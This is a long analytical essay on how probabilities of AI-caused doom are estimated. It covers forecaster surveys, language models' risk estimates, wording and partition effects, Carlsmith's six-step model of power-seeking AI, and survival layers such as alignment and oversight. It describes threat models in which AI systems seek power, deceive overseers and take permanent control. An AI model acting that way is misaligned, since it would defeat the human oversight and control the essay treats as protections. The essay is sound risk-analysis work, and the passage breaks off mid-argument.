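Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His best example is Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, that number has three properties that 38% lacks: it comes from a well-calibrated team, other good forecasters would arrive at something close to it, and an oil trader would make more money by using it than by guessing. Alexander says that anyone who objects to calling it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He then gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 and asks readers to treat it like any other probability.

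An impeachment is also a one-off event, so Alexander is right that uniqueness alone doesn't rule out a useful probability. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. But the 17% estimate for impeachment is useful because of the team's record, the agreement of other forecasters and the trader's profits, and the 20% estimate for AI extinction has no such support. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that skill at forecasting politics carries over to AI extinction, and Alexander doesn't show that it does.

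Under the Cosmos Institute's stricter test, observations must be able to correct the number. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that COVID killed 10% of those infected rather than 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the mistake. But a researcher can raise p(doom) from 5% to 7.5% by swapping one causal story for another, and no data will contradict either figure.

Taken literally, this test would also rule out a 30% chance of rain, which no single outcome can refute. It makes more sense as a complaint that nothing we can observe beforehand bears on p(doom). For COVID, researchers could build models from hospitalization rates and test them against actual deaths. Laboratories now measure how often AI systems deceive people, but no tested model turns those measurements into a probability of extinction.

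Evidence can still change a credence without such a model. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that advanced AI will be easy or hard to control, and a new experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if control is hard as if it is easy. The probability that control is hard should then rise from 50% to 75%. But people have to agree on how likely each result is under each view, and in practice few do.

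Alexander also argues that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Anyone who finds that absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world, and can adjust the estimate accordingly. Yet in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he rejects similar reasoning about a giant alien starship approaching Earth. He says it would be silly to list a hundred things the aliens might want, note that killing us is only one of them, and conclude that the risk is 1%. His 50% also comes from counting possibilities, but he counts only two. If we instead divide the future into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, and give each an equal probability, extinction gets one third, so ignorance doesn't supply a neutral starting point.

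### What follows for policy

Ignorance also doesn't show that the risk is low. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, that existential risk is only one "distant possibility" among many, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander calls inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea" the safe uncertainty fallacy.

People can also make the opposite mistake. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of one at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high.

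Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high. For example, people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. But they also say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, a reader rightly objected that they can't be confident of that if forecasts are as unreliable as they claim.

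A government that decides whether to restrict AI makes an implicit judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if it never estimates one. Suppose a restriction would do as much harm as 800,000 deaths and would halve the risk of losing eight billion lives. If p is that risk without the restriction, the restriction does more good than harm on average when p × 0.5 × 8 billion is more than 800,000, or when p is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the restriction because it would do too much harm is acting as if p were below 0.02%.

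The principle about freedom doesn't settle the matter either. Companies that build advanced AI expose everyone to whatever danger there is, believing it to be acceptable, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor apply their principle only to the state's restrictions, but protecting bystanders is part of a state's job.

Defenders of forecasting add that words like "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer, and that putting numbers on beliefs makes contradictions easier to spot. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. She says she would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled attack shut down the national power grid, and she gives such an attack a 1% chance. Her last two figures imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate, so she has to change at least one of the three. This is a good reason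 for officials to write down numbers and say what would change them. Doing so makes their beliefs more consistent, but it doesn't give them the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor think they owe the public.

### Polls of people and language models

Averaging many people's judgements often improves a forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it helps here, because most forecasters might share the same biases. Poll results also depend heavily on who answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of about 50% on a slightly reworded version of the question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about the danger.

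The form of the question can matter even more. As titotal recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

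Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than human researchers' estimates do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

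This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models had reached their answers independently. They learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. If the errors of any two respondents have the same correlation r, the average of n respondents is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The narrow spread doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because a shared error shifts them all without changing the spread.

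Some of Kauk's other results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That might be a reason for more concern if better models are better judges of the risk, but nobody can check whether they are. And letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, although it raised the upper end of their ranges.

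The models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) search the web and read sources before answering. Harford reports that they estimate a less than 5% chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050. That figure is hard to compare with Kauk's 10%, which has no deadline and covers extinction or a permanent loss of power. Agreement between the two figures wouldn't be independent evidence either, since a model that searches the web can find the same published estimates that other models learned in training.

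Agreement among the models shows what a typical reader of all this writing might conclude, which is useful as a summary of opinion. To test whether the models add anything beyond the published estimates, Kauk suggests training them without those estimates. If the models' estimate were still 10%, it wouldn't simply be copied from a poll, though it would still be based on the same arguments everyone else has read.

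## How the level of description changes the estimate

A forecaster who classes AI with past inventions starts from a risk of extinction near 1%, and one who classes it with more intelligent species starts above 90%. Both describe the same future in different terms. Every forecaster has to choose terms before estimating anything, and the choice often changes the probability, though in principle it shouldn't.

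### What a level of abstraction is

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi defines an observable as a variable together with the values it can take and the feature of the world it stands for. If Peter records people's heights in feet and Ann records them in metres, they are using different observables, even if both write "h". A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster's level might include bouquet, acidity and color, while a buyer's might include maker, region and price.

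Some levels are more detailed versions of others. A driver sees a traffic light as red, amber or green, while an engineer building one needs the wavelength of the light. Every wavelength the lamp can emit belongs to exactly one color, and every color has at least one wavelength. Floridi calls such levels nested.

The level of description determines which questions make sense. If the only observable is a light's color, it makes no sense to ask how bright the light is. Similarly, a forecaster might describe the world of 2100 with one observable that has two values, "AI under control" and "AI out of control". That description leaves out how many AI systems there are, what they can do and who supervises them, which another forecaster might record.

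### Why the level shouldn't matter

Suppose a map f assigns each detailed state s to one coarse state. The probability of a coarse state C is then the sum of the probabilities of the detailed states that make it up:

P(C) = Σ P(s), over all s with f(s) = C.

For example, someone might give these probabilities to four possible futures:

| Detailed future | Probability | Coarse future |
|---|---|---|
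| Nobody builds superhuman AI | 30% | People in control |
| People build it and keep control | 50% | People in control |
| AI takes control and lets people live | 12% | AI in control |
| AI takes control and kills everyone | 8% | AI in control |

At the coarse level, the probability that AI takes control has to be 12% + 8%, or 20%. If this person gave 10% when asked the coarse question, that answer would contradict their finer estimates. A coherent credence can't change just because the level of description is coarser.

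But a coarser description can remove the event we care about. No coarse state in the table corresponds to extinction, so someone working at that level can say only that its probability is at most 20%. Two people with the same beliefs might therefore quote different figures, one 20% and the other 8%.

The formula also doesn't specify where the detailed probabilities should come from. People rarely have a full set of them to add up, and usually start from whatever list of possibilities they already have.

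### Equal shares of different lists

One way to start is to give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous puzzle that exposes a flaw in this rule. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the same circle.

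Suppose we pick the chord's two endpoints at random. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one endpoint, the chord is longer than a side when the other endpoint falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners, so the answer is 1/3. We could instead pick the chord's distance from the center, with every distance up to the radius equally likely. The chord is longer than a side if that distance is less than half the radius, which gives 1/2. Or we could pick the chord's midpoint, with every point inside the circle equally likely. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a circle with the same center, half the radius and a quarter of the area, which gives 1/4.

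All three calculations give the possibilities equal weight, but each uses a different set of possibilities. Specifying how the chord will be drawn resolves the puzzle. For example, if a machine picks two points on the rim at random, the answer is 1/3.

Alexander's 50% estimate for someone who knows nothing about AI also depends on how the outcomes are listed. A pessimist who knows equally little could list extinction, permanent rule by AI, permanent tyranny by whoever owns the AI, and a good future. Three of the four are forms of doom, so giving each equal probability makes the probability of doom 3/4. An optimist with no more knowledge could divide up the good futures instead and get a probability of doom well below 1/2.

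Pessimists often argue that a powerful AI will probably have a fatal goal because hardly any of the goals it could have are compatible with human survival. This argument has a similar weakness, since the proportion of fatal goals depends on how we write the goals down. Defenders reply that friendly goals would be rare on almost any list that wasn't designed to favor them. They may be right, but AI companies don't pick goals at random. They train systems to behave in particular ways, so we would need to know which goals that training tends to produce. A count of possible goals is better evidence the more closely it reflects those tendencies.

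### How listing possibilities changes people's judgment

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The theory predicts that an event will usually seem more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" should seem more likely than "death from an accident", although both describe the same event. Such lists also affect the judgments of experts with relevant knowledge.

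Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested whether listing more diagnoses changes doctors' probability estimates. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two more diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69%, and gastroenteritis got 16% instead of 31%.

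In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the four has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. The excess appears when people judge one specific possibility against several unnamed ones. It didn't appear when Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and another group for the chance that he would die there. Those averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about.

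A survey about AI could easily do the same. If separate groups estimated the chances of extinction by an engineered virus, by autonomous weapons and by a gradual loss of control, their estimates would probably add up to more than another group's single estimate for extinction by AI. But detail doesn't always raise estimates. Later experiments found that listing untypical examples of an event can make it seem less likely. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. That is good advice for forecasters too, although they would still have to decide how specific to be.

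People's estimates also lean towards giving each listed possibility an equal probability, which psychologists call partition dependence. In a classic 2003 study, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across three questions like this, 49% of people given the second kind of wording answered with exactly one divided by the number of possibilities, compared with 19% of those given the first.

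The wording of the question affected estimates even when people had some evidence. In another of the 2003 experiments, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested that the candidate would either get the job or not, and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates. Ding and Feldman (2025, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*) repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the scenarios, including the job application, and no consistent effect on people's willingness to bet.

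According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, people probably start by giving each item on a list an equal probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. We can write their estimate as a weighted average, w/n + (1 − w)q, where n is the number of items, w is the weight on equal probabilities and q is the probability their evidence alone supports. If someone's evidence supports a 5% chance of doom and w is 0.3, a two-item list produces an estimate of 18.5% and a five-item list produces 9.5%. Asking for a range doesn't remove the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it among people who gave lower and upper probabilities.

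The form of the answer can matter far more than the list. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction by AI fell about as steeply. The researchers added examples of rare events at the same time, so we can't tell whether the examples or the format mattered. But the medians moved so far that most people probably didn't have a definite probability in mind.

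An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the format had affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, perhaps lowering superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and experts' by a factor of ten thousand. The experts' 3% would then become 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 1 in 260,000, so the experts would no longer be the more worried group. Those factors are invented, but the gap between the groups is small enough that a modest difference in how they react to the format could remove it.

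AI researchers gave inconsistent answers in the 2023 survey that produced the 5% median for extinction or a similar loss of power. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Anyone who used the survey to model AI risk could have shifted the projected timing of the danger by decades by picking the other question.

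### Detail that a coarse description loses

Floridi describes a version of chess in which a spectator can see which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook that moves up its column seems to stay where it is, and captures seem to happen by chance. The players are following the ordinary rules of chess, but the game looks random to the spectator because knowing only the columns isn't enough to predict what happens next.

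A Markov chain is a model in which a system moves from state to state and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Merging several states into one is called lumping. Take any two lumps, A and B, and let p(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step. The lumped model is itself a Markov chain, whatever the starting mix of detailed states, if

Σ p(i, j), over all j in B,

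is the same for every i in A, and this holds for every pair of lumps. In words, the detailed states inside a lump must all have the same chance of moving to any other given lump. The differences between them then don't matter for predicting the lumps.

Suppose "AI under control" covers two conditions. In the sound condition, people understand their AI systems well and have a 1% chance of losing control in a given year. In the fragile condition, the systems merely happen to be behaving, and the chance is 20%. The coarse description doesn't distinguish the two conditions, but we can't safely lump them together because the yearly risk depends on how likely each one is. With a 95% chance of the sound condition and a 5% chance of the fragile one, the risk is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. With even chances, it is 10.5%.

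The risk over 20 years also depends on whether the condition can change. The table compares a world that stays in its starting condition with one whose condition is drawn again each year with the same probabilities.

| Chance of sound / fragile at the start | Risk in the first year | 20-year risk, new condition each year | 20-year risk, condition never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 1.95% | 33% | 22% |
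| 50% / 50% | 10.5% | 89% | 59% |

The last column is lower because a fragile world tends to fail early, so a world that has lasted is probably sound. If a world is equally likely to be fragile or sound at the start and its condition never changes, ten years without a failure reduce the chance that it is fragile from 50% to 11%, and the yearly risk from 10.5% to 3%. A forecaster with only the coarse model would keep using 10.5%.

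The estimate can also be too low. Suppose a forecaster works out the 1.95% rate correctly from a period when companies were careful, and competition then makes the two conditions equally likely each year. The old rate implies a 33% risk over the next 20 years, but the true risk is 89%. The forecaster couldn't predict this change from the coarse-level record, even if that record were long and accurate.

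This is consistent with the rule for adding up detailed states. A forecaster who tracks both conditions separately can add them up at the end and get the right answer. The error comes from merging them first and then assuming a constant rate.

### When less detail makes prediction easier

More detail doesn't always improve a prediction. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and a similar approach sometimes works for systems that seem too complicated to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* studies cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors, which allows 256 possible rules. Some of these rules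 produce patterns so complicated that finding the result after a million steps seems to require running every step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks would follow. Their condition, which resembles the one for lumping, was that two detailed arrangements with the same block values must still have the same block values after the next step. They found a grouping that met this condition for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 can't be grouped this way or need larger blocks than their computers could handle.

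Their best example is rule 146. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbors are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbor is black. The result looks random. But if we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow a simple rule: a block stays black only if both neighboring blocks are black too. We can therefore predict, without tracking the individual cells, that a run of nine black blocks will lose one block at each end at every step and be gone after five steps.

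This is a good argument for forecasting AI at the level of economies or total computing power rather than individual systems. Something like it may explain why individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat a rule that continued the current trend. But the questions that become easy at a coarse level may not be the ones we care about. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of it that is perfectly predictable, but it predicts only that a particular pattern of five cells will never appear after the start.

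They could also check every grouping, because they knew the underlying rule and could run it on every possible arrangement of a few cells. Nobody has such a rule for companies, governments and future AI systems. A forecaster who chooses a coarse level for AI has to guess that the missing details don't matter. The two kinds of control in the earlier example show how serious a wrong guess can be.

### Steps to doom and layers of survival

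Many forecasters try to make p(doom) easier to estimate by breaking it into parts. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand how useful power would be to them. He breaks the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

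| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

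The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow these steps. He published the estimate in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity might survive, and describe four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of doom is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that any earlier layers have failed.

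If each of four layers has a 10% chance of working, the probability that all four fail and doom follows is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 6.25%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist, who gives each layer 90%, considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist, who gives each layer 10%. That ratio applies to doom, which the pessimist considers 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. The optimist gives survival 99.99% and the pessimist gives it 34%, a ratio of only about three. The same disagreement therefore looks much larger when we compare their estimates of doom than when we compare their estimates of survival.

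Someone with settled beliefs should get the same answer from either method. Carlsmith's figures roughly fit the layers if we replace the cultural plateau with a lack of incentives to build the systems. The chances of protection are then 35% for a technical plateau, 20% for a lack of incentives, 60% for alignment and 74% for stopping the damage before people lose power. The chance that all four fail is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.26, or 5.4%, and his last step brings that back to 5.1%.

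People who form their estimates as they go may not be so consistent. The AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Many of us hesitate to say 95%, even when a step warrants it. If someone gives 90% to each of six steps, the total is 53%. If they split every step in two and still say 90% each time, the total falls to 28%. They would have to give each half-step about 95% to stay consistent. Someone who has no idea and says 50% every time gets 6.25% with four layers and 1.6% with six steps.

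It is also hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, AI systems have caused more than a trillion dollars in damage, despite earlier warnings and strong reasons to prevent it. A world like that is probably worse at controlling AI than ours seems today, so a forecaster who pictures today's institutions will give the fifth step too low a probability.

Carlsmith discusses these objections and replies that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He also rewrote it as an argument that things will go well and got about 95%. But he had deliberately made the versions agree, and he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. Someone who had never seen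 the six-step version would provide a better test.

The multiple-stage problem also applies to the survival stories, although Cappelen and colleagues never discuss it. They hope that starting from survival will put the burden of proof on optimists, but they still calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each layer of protection fails, so a fifth layer would lower the result further. Layers can also fail for the same reason. If alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working and are independent, both fail 25% of the time. If AI systems' skill at deception would defeat both, and nothing else would defeat either, both fail 50% of the time. The method allows for this, because people are supposed to estimate the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, but they have to remember to make the adjustment.

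Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk of doom is at least 5%. If the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. Doom then stays below 5% only if there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. The arithmetic is correct, but some people already put that chance at 75% or more, and it gives them no reason to lower their estimate.

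The case for doubting the 75% depends heavily on the time horizon, which is a few thousand years rather than Carlsmith's 50. Over 3,000 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 26%. Cappelen and colleagues also expect safety methods to fall behind at times as AI gains new abilities, and they think these dangerous periods could account for most of the risk. This repeats the problem of the two hidden conditions, because successful oversight in an average year is weak evidence about the worst years. Their definition of doom also differs from Carlsmith's, since it includes humanity losing the ability to make meaningful choices but not AI merely taking political control. The 6.25% from their middle case and Carlsmith's 5% are therefore close only by coincidence.

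Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on his own total. It ranges from about 1% to about 40% when he uses low and high estimates for the steps, and even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He also says the steps aren't precise enough for a prediction market. Two people could agree on everything that happened up to 2070 and still argue about whether safe systems had been "much harder" to build.

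## Outcomes too vague to be judged true or false

Carlsmith's phrase "much harder" fails the clairvoyance test, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out in 1988. A question passes the test if a clairvoyant who knows everything that will ever happen, but has no judgment of her own, could answer it without asking what we meant. She could say whether the thermometer at Heathrow Airport will go above 35°C next July, but to say whether next summer will be unpleasantly hot, she would have to ask how hot is unpleasant.

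### "Extinct" and "in control"

Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that the friend has probably never considered some of the possibilities, such as people engineering themselves into a different species, copying their minds into computers, or all having themselves frozen for later revival. Even a clairvoyant who saw nine billion minds running on computers in 2126, and no living human bodies, couldn't tell us whether the friend was right.

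One remedy is to define the outcome better. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that the end of the human species needn't be a disaster if our successors are also intelligent and capable of feeling. Her best definition of extinction as a catastrophe is the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. This definition answers the friend's question about engineered descendants. For uploaded minds, the clairvoyant would need to know whether they feel anything, and we may never be able to settle that with a newspaper or an instrument.

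"Humans are in control" is harder to define. Suppose that in 2100 AI systems draft every law and a human president signs them all. Whether she is in control depends on what would happen if she refused. She never refuses, so even a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen would not know the answer.

We could ask instead whether a national government will order the shutdown of an AI system before 2100 and find it still running a year later. The clairvoyant could answer that question, but it leaves out the president who never refuses, which is exactly the kind of future that worries many people who are concerned about losing control.

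*Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends naming an authoritative source, thinking through edge cases, and deciding what to do if the source stops publishing. This advice is sensible for a question about unemployment, but human extinction would leave no source to report it. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction and about catastrophes with a fixed death toll, rather than about existential catastrophe more broadly. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute later guessed that the organizers chose these outcomes because they were easier to define.

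*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. This doesn't remove the vagueness either, because someone could score well by knowing how colleagues use the word "control" without knowing anything about AI.

### Ngo's case for judging whole models

Ngo doubts that better definitions can solve the problem, because nearly all words have fuzzy boundaries. He is arguing against Bayesianism, the view that an ideal reasoner gives every true-or-false claim a credence and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Ngo objects that many claims are neither simply true nor simply false. "There's a grocery store 500 meters from my house" may be roughly true but false to the nearest meter. "There's water in the refrigerator" is true in a sense if the only water is in the cells of an eggplant,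 but it would mislead someone who was thirsty. Ngo thinks it is less wrong to place such claims on a scale between false and true.

People can easily confuse this scale with probability when both are expressed as percentages. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, while another is certain that everyone will upload and considers uploading about a fifth of the way to extinction. Both might say "20%", though they expect different futures.

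Degrees of truth don't combine the way ordinary truths do, because a mostly true claim and an exactly true one can together imply something false. For example, it is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its center. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's center, which would mean there are no mountains. Ngo therefore wants us to assess whole models instead of separate claims. The spherical model is closer to the truth than a flat one and very useful for astronomy, but it is useless for deciding where to ski because it leaves out mountains.

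Ngo thinks Bayesianism works in the special case where we have already thought of every relevant hypothesis and one of them is exactly right, which is rare in science. Bayesians measure evidence in bits. Each bit rules out half of the possibilities, so a thousand bits are enough to pick one theory out of 10^300. If every PhD in fundamental physics had supplied a single bit about how to unite quantum physics with general relativity, he says, physicists would have finished long ago. They haven't because most of the work is constructing a good theory, not choosing one from a list.

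Ngo thinks nobody should be very confident about what superintelligence will do, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it. He also wants people to distinguish credences based on rigorous models from those based on speculation. This is good advice, but he admits that he can't define degrees of truth. Machine-learning researchers can measure how far a model's predictions are from the data, but the result depends on which data they use, and no data from 2100 exist yet.

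### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, replied that degrees of truth throw away the useful information. If an estimate of the distance to the grocery store is wrong, he said, we should ask by how many meters. When a word has several meanings, we should ask which one the speaker intended.

A Bayesian can treat what a friend means by "extinct" as one more unknown. The friend's words, the rest of the conversation and any later explanation are all evidence about it. Ngo asked what would settle the meaning if we already knew the complete physical state of the world, including the friend's brain. Wentworth said that nothing would settle it, and that a Bayesian model can allow for this.

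He compared the meaning to the temperature of a gas. In the standard model of an ideal gas, the particles' velocities follow a bell curve whose width depends on the temperature. Even someone who knows every particle's velocity can only estimate the temperature from them. The typical error is about 8% with 100 particles and less than 0.1% with a million.

Probability theory can represent an uncertain meaning, as Wentworth says, but the gas comparison understates the problem. A flask of gas contains an enormous number of particles, while a friend who has never thought about uploading has given us almost no evidence on whether it counts. Ngo adds that the friend's answer might depend on how we ask, in which case there may be no settled opinion to discover.

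Readers learn little from "my p(doom) is 15%" alone, whether Wentworth or Ngo is right. Wentworth holds that a probability makes sense only within a model that gives its terms a meaning, and he agrees with Ngo that we should think in terms of large models. If Wentworth is right, the speaker can make the figure useful by listing the possible meanings and giving a probability for each. If Ngo is right, the percentage matters much less, and the speaker should explain the model and where it works well or badly.

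### Averaging over meanings

Suppose someone predicts that AI will "take over" by 2100. The phrase might mean several things, and the speaker would give each a different probability.

| What "take over" might mean | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| AI has killed everyone | 2% |
| AI has killed everyone, or rules over people who can't remove it | 10% |
| People no longer make most major decisions, for whatever reason | 35% |

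Each definition includes the one above it. A listener who doesn't know which one the speaker meant might give them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 35%, or 11%.

The 11% is the listener's probability that the prediction will come true in the sense the speaker intended. It would be the right figure for a bet if a judge were going to choose among the definitions with the same probabilities the listener gives them. But it isn't the probability of any of the three outcomes. A government considering shelters against an attempt to kill everyone needs the 2% figure, and using 11% would overstate the danger more than fivefold. A government considering a law that reserves major decisions for people needs the 35% figure.

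The average can also change without anyone learning anything about AI. If the speaker says something that makes the broadest definition seem more likely, the weights might become 20%, 30% and 50%, which raises the average from 11% to 21%. Equal weights wouldn't be neutral here either.

Even complete knowledge of the future might not show whether the prediction is true. If by 2100 people have willingly handed most major decisions to AI but can take them back whenever they like, the prediction is false under the first two definitions and true under the third. With the original weights, the listener's probability rises to 20% and never changes again, so nobody can score the prediction as right or wrong.

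Under Wentworth's approach, the speaker can publish the table instead of the average, and readers can use whichever row they need.

### Losses that last forever

Researchers often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Permanence would be hard to establish even if everyone agreed on what that potential was. A February 2026 post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that no finite amount of observation can settle whether a permanent loss has happened.

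A permanent loss means that there is some year after which humanity never flourishes again. If a computer program eventually stops, we can prove that it does by watching it stop, but we can't prove a permanent loss this way, because humanity might recover the year after we stop watching. We can't disprove one either, because a humanity that is flourishing today might collapse for good tomorrow.

This affects estimates of p(doom) made by simulation, where a forecaster runs many imaginary futures on a computer and counts how many end in doom. A program has to label each future after reading only a finite part of it. If it reads the first million years and answers "doom", it will be wrong if a permanent recovery follows, and if it answers "not doom", it will be wrong if a permanent collapse follows. Any rule the program uses will therefore mislabel some futures.

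The post concludes that a simple definition of doom will mislabel many futures, while a more complicated one can mislabel fewer but needs extra details that neither computation nor data can supply. Those details have to come from the forecaster's own framework. Definitions in between have both problems to some degree.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the post suggests. It guarantees a minimum error that can halve with every bit added to the labelling program. For a 1,000-bit program, about the length of a short text message, the guaranteed minimum is less than 1 in 10^300. The post also shows that labelling every simple future correctly would take a great deal of information that no computer can generate, but a forecaster only needs to label most of the likely ones correctly.

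An event may have an exact probability even if no finite observation can settle whether it happens. If we toss a fair coin forever, the chance that it eventually stops landing heads is zero, though no finite run of tosses could show whether it had stopped. Similarly, suppose AI takes over and people have some chance each year of regaining control for good. The table compares two assumptions about that chance.

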